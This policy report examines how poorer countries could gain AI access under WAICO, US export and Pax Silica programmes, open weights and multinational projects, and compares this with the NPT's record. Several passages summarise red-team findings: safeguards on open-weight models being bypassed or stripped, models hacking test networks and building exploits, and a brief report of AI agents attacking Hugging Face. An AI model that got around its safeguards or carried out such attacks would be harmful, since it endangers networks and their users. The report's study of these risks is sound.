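Xi described WAICO as China's response to the call of the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). At the same event, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said that every nation needs a seat at the table. These statements have substance because WAICO admits countries without asking them to accept restrictions on research, promises them technology, and gives them a vote. Together, these terms are close to what supporters of the development-first position want.

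Chinese developers also release many capable models with open weights, often at low cost. Veronika Blablová, one of the experts in *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), published by the Slovak Asian studies institute CEIAS, thinks WAICO's appeal is that it could provide its members with AI capabilities. She adds that sudden changes in American policy, such as export licences for Anthropic's models, may make China look like the steadier partner.

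The critics in the same collection expect dependence to come through technology, standards and training rather than a vote in the Council. Blablová expects Chinese norms and standards to spread with the models and infrastructure that countries adopt. Michael Caster of the free-expression organisation ARTICLE 19 thinks WAICO will help China normalise state control of information as officials attend its courses and coordinate their standards. Caster also says that China's leadership in AI governance is still more ambition than fact. Blablová thinks that, for now, WAICO mostly brings together projects that China already runs with individual countries.

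What a country accepts will probably determine how dependent it becomes. Ethiopia, a founding member, could send engineers to a course in China, download an open-weight Chinese model and adapt it to Tigrinya on its own machines. If relations with Beijing later broke down, it would keep both the model and the engineers. If its clinics instead relied on a model hosted by a Chinese company in a Chinese-built data centre, the company could stop the service, just as an American supplier could.

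Even the safer route involves some dependence, because Ethiopia would need new versions. Alicia García Herrero, an economist who also contributed to the CEIAS collection, warns that Chinese developers find it hard to profit from open weights and may lack the money to keep competing. Blablová also raises a safety problem, citing studies in which the safeguards of some leading Chinese models were easier to get around than those of comparable Western ones. She suggests that WAICO could help by encouraging stricter testing.

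Several countries are avoiding a choice between the camps. Kenya, South Africa and Kazakhstan helped found WAICO in July, and in September their leaders or ministers signed the Finnish and Norwegian call for control of frontier models. Supporting both makes sense because WAICO offers development, the September call is for oversight, and neither commits a government to much.

### The Global South's own stake in safety

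The strongest challenge to putting development first comes from researchers who are also concerned about poorer countries. Abungu and colleagues argue that highly capable AI could do particular damage in the Global South. Companies in rich countries could automate the call-centre and IT services they now buy from abroad. Cheap autonomous weapons could worsen wars in regions that already have many. Africa had more than 50 conflicts between non-state groups in 2017, and foreign governments have a record of arming the sides they favour.

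Governments could be part of the danger. Abungu and colleagues point to reports of AI surveillance of journalists and politicians in Uganda and Zimbabwe, and to weak courts and data-protection laws that leave people with little defence. They also cite surveys in which people in Brazil, India and South Africa trusted AI more than people in richer countries did, which could make them easier to manipulate. Finally, they worry that people could lose control of a highly capable system, with catastrophic results, which is also the concern behind the draft treaty.

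This last concern has become more credible since 2024. One of the paper's examples of an autonomous agent was a system that could order a pizza by telephone, and the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were much more capable.

Supporters of putting development first have a good answer to most of these dangers. A country needs skilled regulators, working courts and secure computer systems to protect itself from surveillance, fraud or cyberattacks, and capacity-building funds can pay for these. If poorer countries face more of the risk, they also have a stronger claim to a vote on the rules. But a better court in Kampala can't stop a laboratory in California or Beijing from losing control of a system. Someone has to restrain the developer to prevent that, and a poor country that delays restraint until it has caught up risks its own people's lives.

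Governments in the Global South may also have more influence over that outcome than people usually assume. Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023) argue in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* that these governments' domestic rules will matter if their countries host the supercomputers or data centres that train advanced models, or if local developers retrain powerful open-weight ones. By 2023, India had built 18 supercomputers under a national programme. Developing countries have also shaped international agreements, including those on climate change and patents.

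Abungu, Malonza and Adan ask what would happen if these governments came to regard highly capable AI as crucial to their development. Nigeria's speech in September came close to that view. A government that holds it has a reason to oppose any limit on frontier research, including one that would protect its own citizens. Pakistan avoids this problem by leaving room for slower research and asking that access to existing technology stay open. Whether other governments could accept that combination depends partly on how much useful technology they can get without waiting for a treaty.

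## The case for spreading AI through markets, alliances and open models

Supporters of markets, alliances and open models think poorer countries can get useful AI sooner without a treaty. A company can sell a model abroad as soon as the model is finished, or publish the weights for anyone to download. A treaty takes years to negotiate, and governments then have to ratify and fund it. Open-weight models have already reached most countries without negotiations between governments.

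They also worry that a treaty authority that decides which training runs are safe would also decide who may compete with today's leaders. The draft treaty to halt frontier research gives this worry some support, because the United States and China could each veto inspectors' decisions and would keep the models their companies had already trained. The authority would also have to judge in advance which uses of AI are worth allowing, whereas in a market thousands of firms try different uses and customers drop the ones that don't work.

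### Milei's promise to AI companies

Argentina's president, Javier Milei, took this view at the UN General Assembly on 23 September 2026. According to CNN Chile's *Milei promete ante la ONU poca regulación y beneficios fiscales* (2026), he promised not to regulate AI preventively, and offered tax breaks and limited liability to companies that operate with AI agents. He said advances in AI call for "prudence, but not fear", and warned against making the state a permanent obstacle to human initiative.

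Milei expects AI to multiply productivity by amounts nobody yet understands. Política Argentina's *Milei desafió las regulaciones sobre IA* (2026) reports that he rejected warnings of mass unemployment and compared AI with the industrial revolution. He also has no faith in the UN, which would probably host a treaty. In his General Assembly speech, reproduced in Gallardo's *El discurso completo de Javier Milei en la Asamblea General*, he called the UN "useless" and said it fed a caste of parasites.

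But according to *Milei, sobre la IA* (Martinez, 2026), Milei said that AI isn't geopolitically neutral and that the West must lead its development so that the technology respects life, liberty and private property. This isn't an argument for free trade with everyone, since a consistent free-trader would let an Argentine hospital buy a Chinese model if it were the best value.

His promise of limited liability matters for safety. Argentina is debating a bill, backed by Milei's government, that would allow companies with no human staff. Suppose such a company has $1 million in capital and its AI agents cause $50 million of damage to hospitals abroad. The victims could recover at most $1 million from the company, so its owners would have much less reason to be careful. Critics in Argentina fear that nobody would be held responsible for the harm such companies cause.

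Argentina could also become a compute haven of the sort that worries supporters of an exchange. Milei advertises its energy, minerals and engineers along with its light regulation. Argentina is a long way from hosting frontier training but is a much more plausible site than a country without reliable electricity.

### What Washington asks of developers and offers to buyers

American policy comes closest to putting this position into practice. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs officials to develop classified tests of how well AI models can attack computers. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

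Developers may ask whether a model qualifies, and may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", which may be well before the public gets it. The government can help choose those partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out using this process to create a mandatory licence for developing or releasing a model. The order gives officials no new power to stop a release, even if they find something alarming during the 30 days.

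The tests are also narrow. A model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at designing viruses might never be covered. Tanner and colleagues note that the order doesn't say what officials should evaluate during the 30 days, beyond whether the model is covered. A separate government centre has agreements to evaluate models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI before their release, but it is unclear how its work will fit with the order.

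Trump also wants American rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get better cyber defences, including covered models where appropriate. A hospital in Malawi may face the same attackers, but the order does not assign anyone to help it.

Washington's offer to other countries is the American AI Exports Program. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, promoted it in February 2026 at a summit in India. In the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026), Kratsios warns that developing countries are falling behind and urges them to adopt AI quickly in health care, education, energy, farming and public services. He rejects global governance, arguing that adoption can't lead to a better future under "bureaucracies and centralized control".

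The programme sells an AI "stack", a package that can include anything from chips and data centres to models and applications. Under newer parts of the programme, the Commerce Department will include partner countries' own AI companies in the packages, and Peace Corps volunteers will help governments deploy applications. The Treasury is starting a World Bank fund for countries that struggle to adopt AI, and American export and development banks will offer finance. These measures are a form of capacity-building because they use public money and staff. A health ministry that needed help installing a triage tool might find the volunteers more useful than a cheaper model. However, the announcement gave no amounts, and the US government can decide which countries to help.

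Kratsios tells buyers to aim for "strategic autonomy" rather than full self-sufficiency. They would keep sensitive data at home and build their own services on American technology. That could be a sensible bargain for a country that can't afford its own chips or models, but the country would still need American companies for upgrades and replacements.

### Membership of Pax Silica

The United States has also organised its suppliers and partners into a group called Pax Silica. It covers the minerals, energy, chips and data centres that AI needs and aims to reduce dependence on China, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026). Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States signed its founding declaration in December 2025.

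Ten more signatories joined the American group in June 2026: five from Latin America (Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama), four from Europe (Germany, Greece, the Netherlands and the EU), and Kazakhstan. Tanner and colleagues put the new total at 24, with Taiwan endorsing the principles separately. None of the ten is African, and none is a low-income country. Kazakhstan has since also signed up to China's WAICO, so joining the American group evidently doesn't prevent a country from dealing with the group's rivals.

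Members gain a promise of access to technology. *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) says they "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners", covering everything from minerals and chips to frontier models. Members also hope to attract private investment. The public money announced after the June summit is modest. The State Department expects to fund three agreements worth between $1 million and $50 million each, or at most $150 million in total, for a system that would certify where chips, AI equipment and minerals come from and speed them through customs. Panama's ports will try the system first.

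In return, members say they will cooperate on screening foreign investment and on protecting sensitive technology and infrastructure from unwanted access or control. They also plan to build trusted networks and to act against overcapacity and dumping, the sale of goods abroad at unfairly low prices. A member that honoured these commitments might have to turn down a cheap Chinese data centre, although the declaration doesn't name China. Chile sells much of its copper to China, so offending Beijing could cost it more than it gains from Pax Silica.

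The declaration isn't binding, so Washington can't force Chile to refuse the data centre, and Chile can't demand chips. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* reports further criticisms that the group is unfocused, centred on the United States, and inconsistent in leaving out Canada and Mexico, but still defends it as the best-placed grouping of its kind.

A wider group of 34 countries joined the United States in the AI Opportunity Partnership at the same summit. Their *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, supports "pro-innovation" regulation, more cross-border venture capital, wider access to compute, and both open and closed models. The signatories will also explore exporting AI technology together. Signing requires very little of a government. The statement contains no shared limit on risk, no test that a model must pass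 before release, and no money for countries that can't pay.

Pax Silica might still help to produce a register of chips that supporters of limits could use. The United Arab Emirates has proposed a platform that would show where advanced American chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorised, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026). Inspectors enforcing a ceiling on training would need much the same information. But China would hardly trust a register run by the United States and its partners, and the register would cover only American chips.

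### A frontier developer owned by several countries

Some researchers think mid-sized countries should build frontier AI together, so they don't depend on American or Chinese companies. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, call these countries "AI bridge powers". They have good researchers, data and computers, but not enough to keep up alone. The group behind the plan includes a former chief scientific adviser to the Indian government and Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel.

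Abecassis and colleagues describe countries as now having to choose between dependency and weakness. Buying foreign AI systems risks having their data copied or their service cut off, while avoiding those systems may leave them behind economically and militarily.

Pooling makes sense for training, which costs the same however many people later use the model, so each additional member reduces everyone's share. The cost of running a model rises with the number of users, so each country can pay for its own. Abecassis and colleagues project that the cost of the leading training run will rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028. Twenty equal members would each pay $330 million for one run at the 2028 price, but they would need several runs, and the leading cluster of chips would cost another $20.6 billion.

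The plan looks strongest on talent. Of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That figure includes people who left home long ago for well-paid jobs in California, so it is an upper limit on how many the project could attract. Members would also share the cost of having experts label data by hand.

Compute is a much bigger problem. In October 2025, known machines in the United States had the computing power of about 1,079,000 H100 chips, against 79,000 for the other six G7 countries combined. The EU has committed more than €20 billion to new AI computing centres, an amount the five largest American investors would spend in less than two weeks at the rate projected for 2026. Abecassis and colleagues respond that better methods can close some of the gap, and point to DeepSeek and the French developer Mistral,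 which came fairly close to the frontier with less money.

Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey add in *Access is Not Safety* that data centres in several countries can now work on the same training run, though nobody has yet shown that the newest techniques work at the scale of the largest models. They also acknowledge that the partnership wouldn't produce chips and would still have to buy them, mostly from American companies. Its members would therefore depend more on foreign hardware than on foreign models.

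Whether poorer countries could join on fair terms depends on rules that nobody has written. Abecassis and colleagues suggest that members might contribute money, compute, data or talent and receive access and licensing rights in proportion. If contributions followed national income, a poor country with 0.1% of the members' combined income would owe $6.6 million towards a $6.6 billion training run, which many governments could afford. But if it also received only 0.1% of the access, a country with a large population would get very little per person.

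A fairer arrangement would guarantee every member a minimum level of access based on its population. It could also count electricity or data in local languages toward the fee, though someone would have to set a price for data such as Tigrinya medical records. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey want to start with a small group and expand later, so the founders would probably settle voting and ownership before poorer countries joined. Including a few of those countries from the start would help, but it would slow the process somewhat.

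The project would also add another developer to the race. Abecassis and colleagues hope it would set a good example on safety, but Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey admit that a partnership wouldn't favour safety by default. The draft treaty to halt frontier research would forbid the project's largest training runs. If countries learned to train strong models across many sites, inspectors would also have more trouble detecting secret training.

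### Prices, dependence and dangerous research

The argument for markets is most persuasive on price. When several companies offer similar models, buyers can switch, which gives each company a reason to charge less. Chinese open-weight releases increase that pressure. But in the poorest countries, prices would have to fall much further. The hosted model that cost an Ethiopian user $18 a month, or 17% of GDP per person, would have to cost about $2 to bring that share down to 2%. Competition might well achieve that for ordinary models, as it has in other kinds of software.

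Spreading AI through markets does less for people whom suppliers don't expect to profit from. Wiaterek and Snoeij argue that market incentives discourage companies from investing in poorer countries, because the returns look low and the regulatory risks high. India can bargain because it is OpenAI's second-largest market, but few other poor countries are large enough to matter much to a supplier. Smaller countries could buy as a group, which is compatible with a market approach, but somebody would have to organise and pay for that.

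Competition also protects buyers less well at the frontier. Abecassis and colleagues think that high training costs and low running costs favour a few dominant companies, which weakens the hope that many suppliers will keep competing. Governments can also overrule the companies. In June 2026, the US government barred foreigners from Anthropic's most capable cyber model for almost three weeks. At the Pax Silica summit that month, Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, defended a "very careful, deliberate approach" to releasing advanced models, partly to protect friendly countries, according to The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026). This approach may be wise, but it gives one government central control over access to the models.

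Open weights protect a ministry better against being cut off, but its copy will lag behind the newest closed models. Abecassis and colleagues also expect security agencies to press developers to stop releasing weights once open models become dangerous enough. A country that relied on future releases could then be left with an ageing model and no replacement.

Lower prices don't limit dangerous research. Companies have reasons to avoid accidents, including lawsuits and lost customers, but they can't compensate the world for a system that nobody can stop. Competition also gives each developer a reason to move before its rivals. Under Executive Order 14409, no American official has the job of deciding whether a training run is too dangerous to begin, and none of the signatories to the AI Opportunity Partnership has agreed to make that decision jointly.

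Pax Silica's members would be unusually well placed to enforce such a decision. With Taiwan's cooperation, they could control the supply of the chip-making machines, leading-edge chips and chip designs that most frontier developers need. So far they have agreed to use that position to secure their own supplies and expand their AI industries.

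## What can be transferred without spreading dangerous capabilities

All four positions would let some AI technology reach poorer countries, but this could mean anything from an app that recognises crop disease to the methods for training a frontier model. Dennis and colleagues distinguish finished AI systems from the resources needed to build them. The most important difference for safety is how much control passes to the recipient, because that largely determines what the giver can still do if something goes wrong.

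### From a finished app to the know-how behind it

A finished application does one job. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes an app that lets farmers in East Africa diagnose cassava disease by pointing a phone at a leaf. The model is small enough to run on the phone, so the app works without a signal. The farmers can't repurpose the app, and its developer has little reason to take it back. It costs almost nothing to run, but somebody has to pay for an update when a new disease appears.

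Some finished applications are harmful when they work as intended, such as face recognition for a police force that tracks journalists. Others are a thin layer over a general-purpose model. If a triage assistant will also explain how to break into a computer, the health ministry has in effect bought hosted access to the underlying model.

With hosted access, the ministry usually pays for each use and can build its own services on the model. The owner can end the service, log requests, filter answers, ban abusive users and fix safeguards that users have bypassed. It can also give different customers different versions. For example, OpenAI reserves the version of GPT-6.2 Astra with fewer restrictions on hacking for approved security specialists, whom it continues to monitor, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

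A recipient that rents compute abroad chooses what to run on it. It could adapt an open-weight model to Tigrinya, or train a small model from scratch, and download the result. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) proposes that India's public supercomputers serve partner countries in roughly this way, by offering compute credits, hosting multilingual models and training government teams. When a data-centre company provides the compute, it maintains the machines, and the customer or a donor pays by the hour. The company knows who the customer is and how many chips the customer uses, but often doesn't know what they are used for. A customer could strip the safeguards from a model and run hundreds of copies for fraud. The company can cancel the contract, but it can't retrieve anything the customer has already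 downloaded.

If the chips are in the recipient's own country, no foreign company can cancel the contract, and patients' records can stay there. Suppliers can still refuse to sell spare parts and newer chips, so a cut-off would reduce the country's capacity over several years. The recipient also pays for everything, and at 2025 prices, 16 H100s that last five years cost about $100,000 a year before electricity, cooling and technicians. The possible misuse is the same as with rented chips, but only the home government is well placed to notice it, and that government may be responsible for it.

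The recipient can run open-weight models on those chips. The AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests frontier models, points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that developers of open-weight models can't monitor or ban users, and that people with the weights can often undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests. The non-profit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, refused none of the hacking or biology tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

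A developer can't publish weights for a health ministry alone, because criminals can download them too.

Large models are free to download but expensive to run. Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At one byte each, the parameters alone would fill the memory of four H100s. A ministry would realistically need eight, or about $250,000 of hardware. Smaller models soon become good enough for many purposes, though. *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings by the American research group Epoch AI, includes a 2025 estimate that models able to run on consumer graphics chips match frontier performance within a year. This benefits criminals as much as it does clinics with little money.

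Know-how for training models is slower to pass on, because weights don't come with full instructions for making them. None of the sixteen notable open releases that Mozilla examined included the full recipe for its data, although a Swiss public consortium has released the weights, data and training code of its national model. Engineers learn much of the rest by working with people who have trained models before. Bioni, Pigatto and colleagues recommend in *Reducing Global Imbalances in AI* that the G7 fund joint appointments, short exchanges and multinational research hubs, and create a special research visa.

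An engineer who returned from such an exchange could build a speech model for a language that no company serves, as a broadcaster in New Zealand has done for Māori. But if the engineer had learned to train large models with less compute, they could also help a secret project get around a compute ceiling, and no one could take that knowledge back. Teaching people to test, adapt and secure existing models would meet most of a poorer country's needs without passing on frontier training methods. The host normally pays during the exchange, and afterwards the home country has to offer a salary high enough to bring the engineer back.

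| Form | What the recipient can do alone | What somebody could misuse it for | Can the giver withdraw it? | Who pays to run it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished application | Use it for one job | Harm within that job, such as surveillance | Yes if hosted; usually not if it runs on the user's device | The user, or the supplier through its fee |
| Hosted access | Build services on the model | Fraud or hacking that gets past the filters | Yes, at once | The supplier, which charges for use |
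| Compute rented abroad | Adapt or train models and download them | Removing safeguards; running many copies | Yes, except for what the user has copied | The recipient or a donor, by the hour |
| Compute at home | Run any model it has, with data kept at home | The same, with less chance that outsiders notice | No, but suppliers can refuse parts and new chips | The recipient |
| Open-weight model | Run, change and keep the model | Anything the model can do, by anyone | No | Whoever runs it |
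| Know-how and staff exchange | Train new models, if it has the compute | Secret training; evading a compute ceiling | No | The host at first, then the recipient |

### The power to withdraw

The conflict between preventing misuse and guaranteeing access is clearest in the choice between hosted access and open weights. A supplier that hosts a model can cut off a ministry for attacking a neighbour's computers, but it can also do so during a trade dispute. If the supplier hands over the weights, it can do neither. Bioni and colleagues call today's access "fragile and reversible". That is a problem for a clinic that depends on a model, but reversibility is also the main reason a developer might agree to share a powerful one.

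However, the two sides aren't always worried about the same use of this power. A supplier can usually stop ordinary misuse by blocking a particular user, such as a criminal with a stolen ministry password, but to put pressure on a government it has to threaten the whole country's service. An agreement could leave suppliers free to block individual accounts while making it much harder to cut off a country. This would fail if the government itself were running the attacks, since blocking the user would then mean blocking the state.

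The conflict is also weaker when a system can do little harm. A developer loses no useful protection by giving the cassava app away permanently. The difficult cases are general-purpose models that are very good at hacking or biology. For these, it matters how dangerous they are now and how long anyone can keep their abilities from spreading.

### How far open-weight models trail

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) scores models on a common index and measures how long ago a publicly available closed model first reached the best open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model, and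 Kimi's was only 64 days when its weights came out in November.

Open-weight models seem to lag further behind closed models in cybersecurity than in general capabilities. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports Epoch AI's October estimate that GLM-5.3 is at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. On Epoch AI's general index, open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January. The AI Security Institute measured a cyber lag of four to seven months for models from the first half of 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

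These figures depend on the test. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, found the reverse order in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). It judged the June model similar to a closed model from the previous December in overall ability, but to one from February in hacking. *How far behind are open models?*, an undated comparison of 17 benchmarks, finds a lag of eight to ten months when the test questions are private and four to six when they are public, perhaps because some developers tune their models to the public questions.

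The estimates suggest that a government that withholds a capability delays its spread by between a few months and most of a year. They don't show whether a poor country could afford to run a model once it can download it, or whether Chinese developers will keep publishing weights. Raschka also points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the lag behind their best internal systems could be longer.

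### Hacking tests

The strongest evidence of danger comes from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that the UK's AI Security Institute spent five months building. It had many standard defences and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs it completed and GPT-6 Astra on all 11, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median success took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

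In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the best model the AI Security Institute had tested by then, completed an attack on a weakly defended network in 3 of 10 attempts. The network contained a deliberately planted attack route.

The testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what a ministry, or someone who stole its password, could do with the public version. The test network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. No security team was watching it, so a model that took it over might still set off alarms in a monitored network. A setup error also gave the models more access at the start than the institute had intended. The institute nevertheless calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", because the test shows what the models can do in that network but doesn't measure the most they can do.

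The test applies most directly to the less restricted versions, which a government's own defenders would want. Britain is already trying frontier models in its public-sector cyber defence, according to the case study *When AI Leaves the Lab*. A partner government with the same access could look for weaknesses in its own hospitals' computers, or break into a rival's for a few hundred dollars. The developer would have some chance of seeing and stopping the attack under hosted access, but none once the government had the weights.

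The institute didn't test an open-weight model on Zero Energy. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November 2026, so if the six-to-seven-month lag held, an open-weight model would match it around May or June 2027. That is only an extrapolation, but today's open-weight models can already do serious damage.

Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave the model GLM-5.3 a set of security fixes that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser but had not yet delivered to users. The model identified the flaws being fixed and built attacks that could steal files and passwords from anyone who opened a web page. It succeeded for six Firefox releases, at a cost of about $1,000 each. The experiment covered only the time before the fixes reached users, and a government office that installs updates months late would be exposed for much longer.

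Safeguards didn't help much. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got around GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against protected Claude models. They work at Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but the British institute also found that safeguards hardly impeded its tests of recent open-weight models.

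The Five Eyes cyber-security agencies have warned organisations to prepare. Risky Business News' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* interprets this warning as an admission that nobody can now restrict AI's offensive abilities to well-meaning users. If so, refusing defensive tools to poorer countries would leave them open to attackers who already have offensive ones.

### The biology trial

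The best experiment on biology is less alarming, but also less conclusive. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks, the participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together model how a laboratory makes a virus from its genetic sequence.

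Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the other group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the other group, though that difference could be due to chance. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 times (a slight hindrance) to 2.62 times.

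So few people completed the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing them, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. The results still make a very large benefit to novices unlikely, at least with mid-2025 models. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that practical skill was a large part of the difficulty.

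This is mildly reassuring about giving health workers and students access to models of that generation. It is much weaker evidence about a state weapons programme, whose scientists already have the skills that the novices lacked. Governments can also no longer decide whether to share that level of ability, because all the lag estimates imply that open-weight models have overtaken the general abilities of the mid-2025 frontier. Decisions about today's closed models therefore need newer trials.

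### Making access harder to withdraw

Bioni and colleagues want the G7 to guarantee lasting access to AI through continuity clauses, among other measures. A clause could require a supplier to give a health ministry six months' notice, return its data and keep the old version running while the ministry tested a replacement. The supplier could still block an account at once if it found evidence of an attack. Someone independent would have to review that evidence afterwards, or suppliers could use "security" as an excuse for any cut-off. The clause would work reasonably well against a company that simply wanted to drop an unprofitable customer. It would do little if the company's own government ordered it to end access, as the US government did in June 2026 when it barred foreigners from Anthropic's most capable cyber model.

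Jointly governed data centres are meant to solve that problem by dividing the power to withdraw access. Suppose five countries own a data centre and any one can suspend a user for three days, but a longer suspension needs four votes. One country could then respond quickly to an attack without being able to cut off another member indefinitely. The developer would have to place a copy of its model there and give up sole control of it, which companies would resist for their most valuable models. The host country could also seize the data centre. Bioni and colleagues suggest starting with a shared cluster for public-interest research among "like-minded economies", and poorer countries would need a place in that group to benefit.

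Regional hosting is easier to arrange. A data centre in Kenya or India could serve neighbouring countries, which would share the cost and keep their data closer to home. The foreign developer may still be able to withdraw the service if the centre runs a closed model under licence. With an open-weight model, the developer could not do this, but the host country could. An Ethiopian clinic using an open-weight model in a Kenyan data centre would therefore depend on Kenya instead of the United States or China. The clinic might prefer that, particularly if a second regional centre could take over.

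With delayed release, a developer first offers a new model only as a hosted service, then publishes the weights once testers have examined it and defenders have had time to prepare. Recipients eventually get a copy that nobody can take away. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while selected security partners tested it. Anthropic went further with Mythos Preview, giving early access to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. By September, five months after Mythos Preview was announced, Fasano and colleagues judged that GLM-5.3 had similarly strong hacking abilities.

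How long a delay is worthwhile depends on what other developers do. If a rival will publish an equally capable model after six months, an American company that waits a year makes poorer countries wait the last six months for little benefit to defenders. A delay of two weeks probably isn't enough to repair much of the software that the model can attack. American and Chinese developers would therefore need roughly the same schedule. They would also need to agree on which tests a model must pass, including some in less-used languages, where safeguards tend to be weaker.

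Delaying a model's publication protects better against cyberattacks than against biological weapons, because engineers can repair a browser in weeks, while a vaccine against a new virus takes much longer to develop and distribute. A model that gave substantial help with biological weapons might never be safe to publish.

A halt to frontier research would remove one advantage of delayed release. At present, defenders can have a stronger closed model by the time attackers download an older one. Under a halt, no stronger model would follow, so publishing the final generation's weights would give attackers and defenders the same tool. Governments might then keep that generation closed indefinitely and offer it only as a hosted service, leaving poorer countries with the form of access that a supplier can most easily withdraw.

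## Whether promises of technology are kept: the record of earlier agreements

Since the 1960s, governments have negotiated agreements that offer technology in return for limits, covering nuclear weapons, the ozone layer and the deep seabed. They are now negotiating another on dangerous viruses. The ozone agreement worked very well. Rich countries had the promise of technology removed from the seabed agreement before it took effect.

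### Nuclear energy for countries that gave up the bomb

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, lets the five countries that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 keep them. All other members promise never to acquire any and accept inspections by the IAEA, the international nuclear agency. In return, Article IV recognises their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy. Members also promise to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information, with consideration for developing countries.

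The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is much more precise about its limits on weapons than about its promise to share technology. Inspectors can establish whether a country has diverted plutonium, but there is no test for whether an exchange of technology is the "fullest possible", as the treaty requires. The treaty also doesn't specify how much money is owed, who must supply the technology, or which tribunal would hear disputes. Article V also promises members low-cost access to nuclear explosions for peaceful uses such as digging canals, but no nuclear power ever provided it.

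The IAEA's member states pay for inspections through compulsory dues, but technical cooperation depends mainly on a voluntary fund. This cooperation includes radiotherapy, crop breeding and pest control as well as nuclear power. The fund's target in the early 2020s was about €90 million a year, an average of €600,000 for each of some 150 countries and territories. The fund has paid for useful work, such as helping Zanzibar get rid of the tsetse fly, but a country's average share would cover only a small part of the cost of a power station.

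Poorer countries have little control over the terms. Each member of the IAEA has one vote in its General Conference, but a 35-member board runs most of the agency's business, and some of its seats are reserved for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology. Any amendment to the NPT needs the consent of all five recognised nuclear powers.

India, which never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), tested a nuclear device in May 1974. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied as aid, with heavy water from the United States, on the understanding that India would use it peacefully. India called the test a peaceful explosion. Seven supplier countries, including the Soviet Union, then began meeting in London to agree on export rules. Their guidelines, published in 1978, urged restraint in selling the equipment that enriches uranium or extracts plutonium.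 No developing country took part in those first meetings, and NPT members that had kept their promises faced tighter terms because of India's test.

The United States also changed its terms for existing customers. In 1963 it agreed to fuel India's Tarapur power station for 30 years, but a 1978 American law required buyers to allow inspection of all their nuclear facilities. India refused, and the shipments ended. France took over the supply in 1982, so Tarapur kept running.

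In 2008, the suppliers' group, by then much larger, exempted India from its main condition for nuclear trade. India could then buy foreign reactors and fuel without joining the NPT or giving up its weapons. A country that had accepted the treaty's restrictions 40 years earlier could reasonably have asked what it had gained by signing.

Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than many governments feared in the 1960s. Article IV probably explains only a small part of this. American and Soviet alliances protected many countries that could have built a bomb, and both superpowers pressured those that tried.

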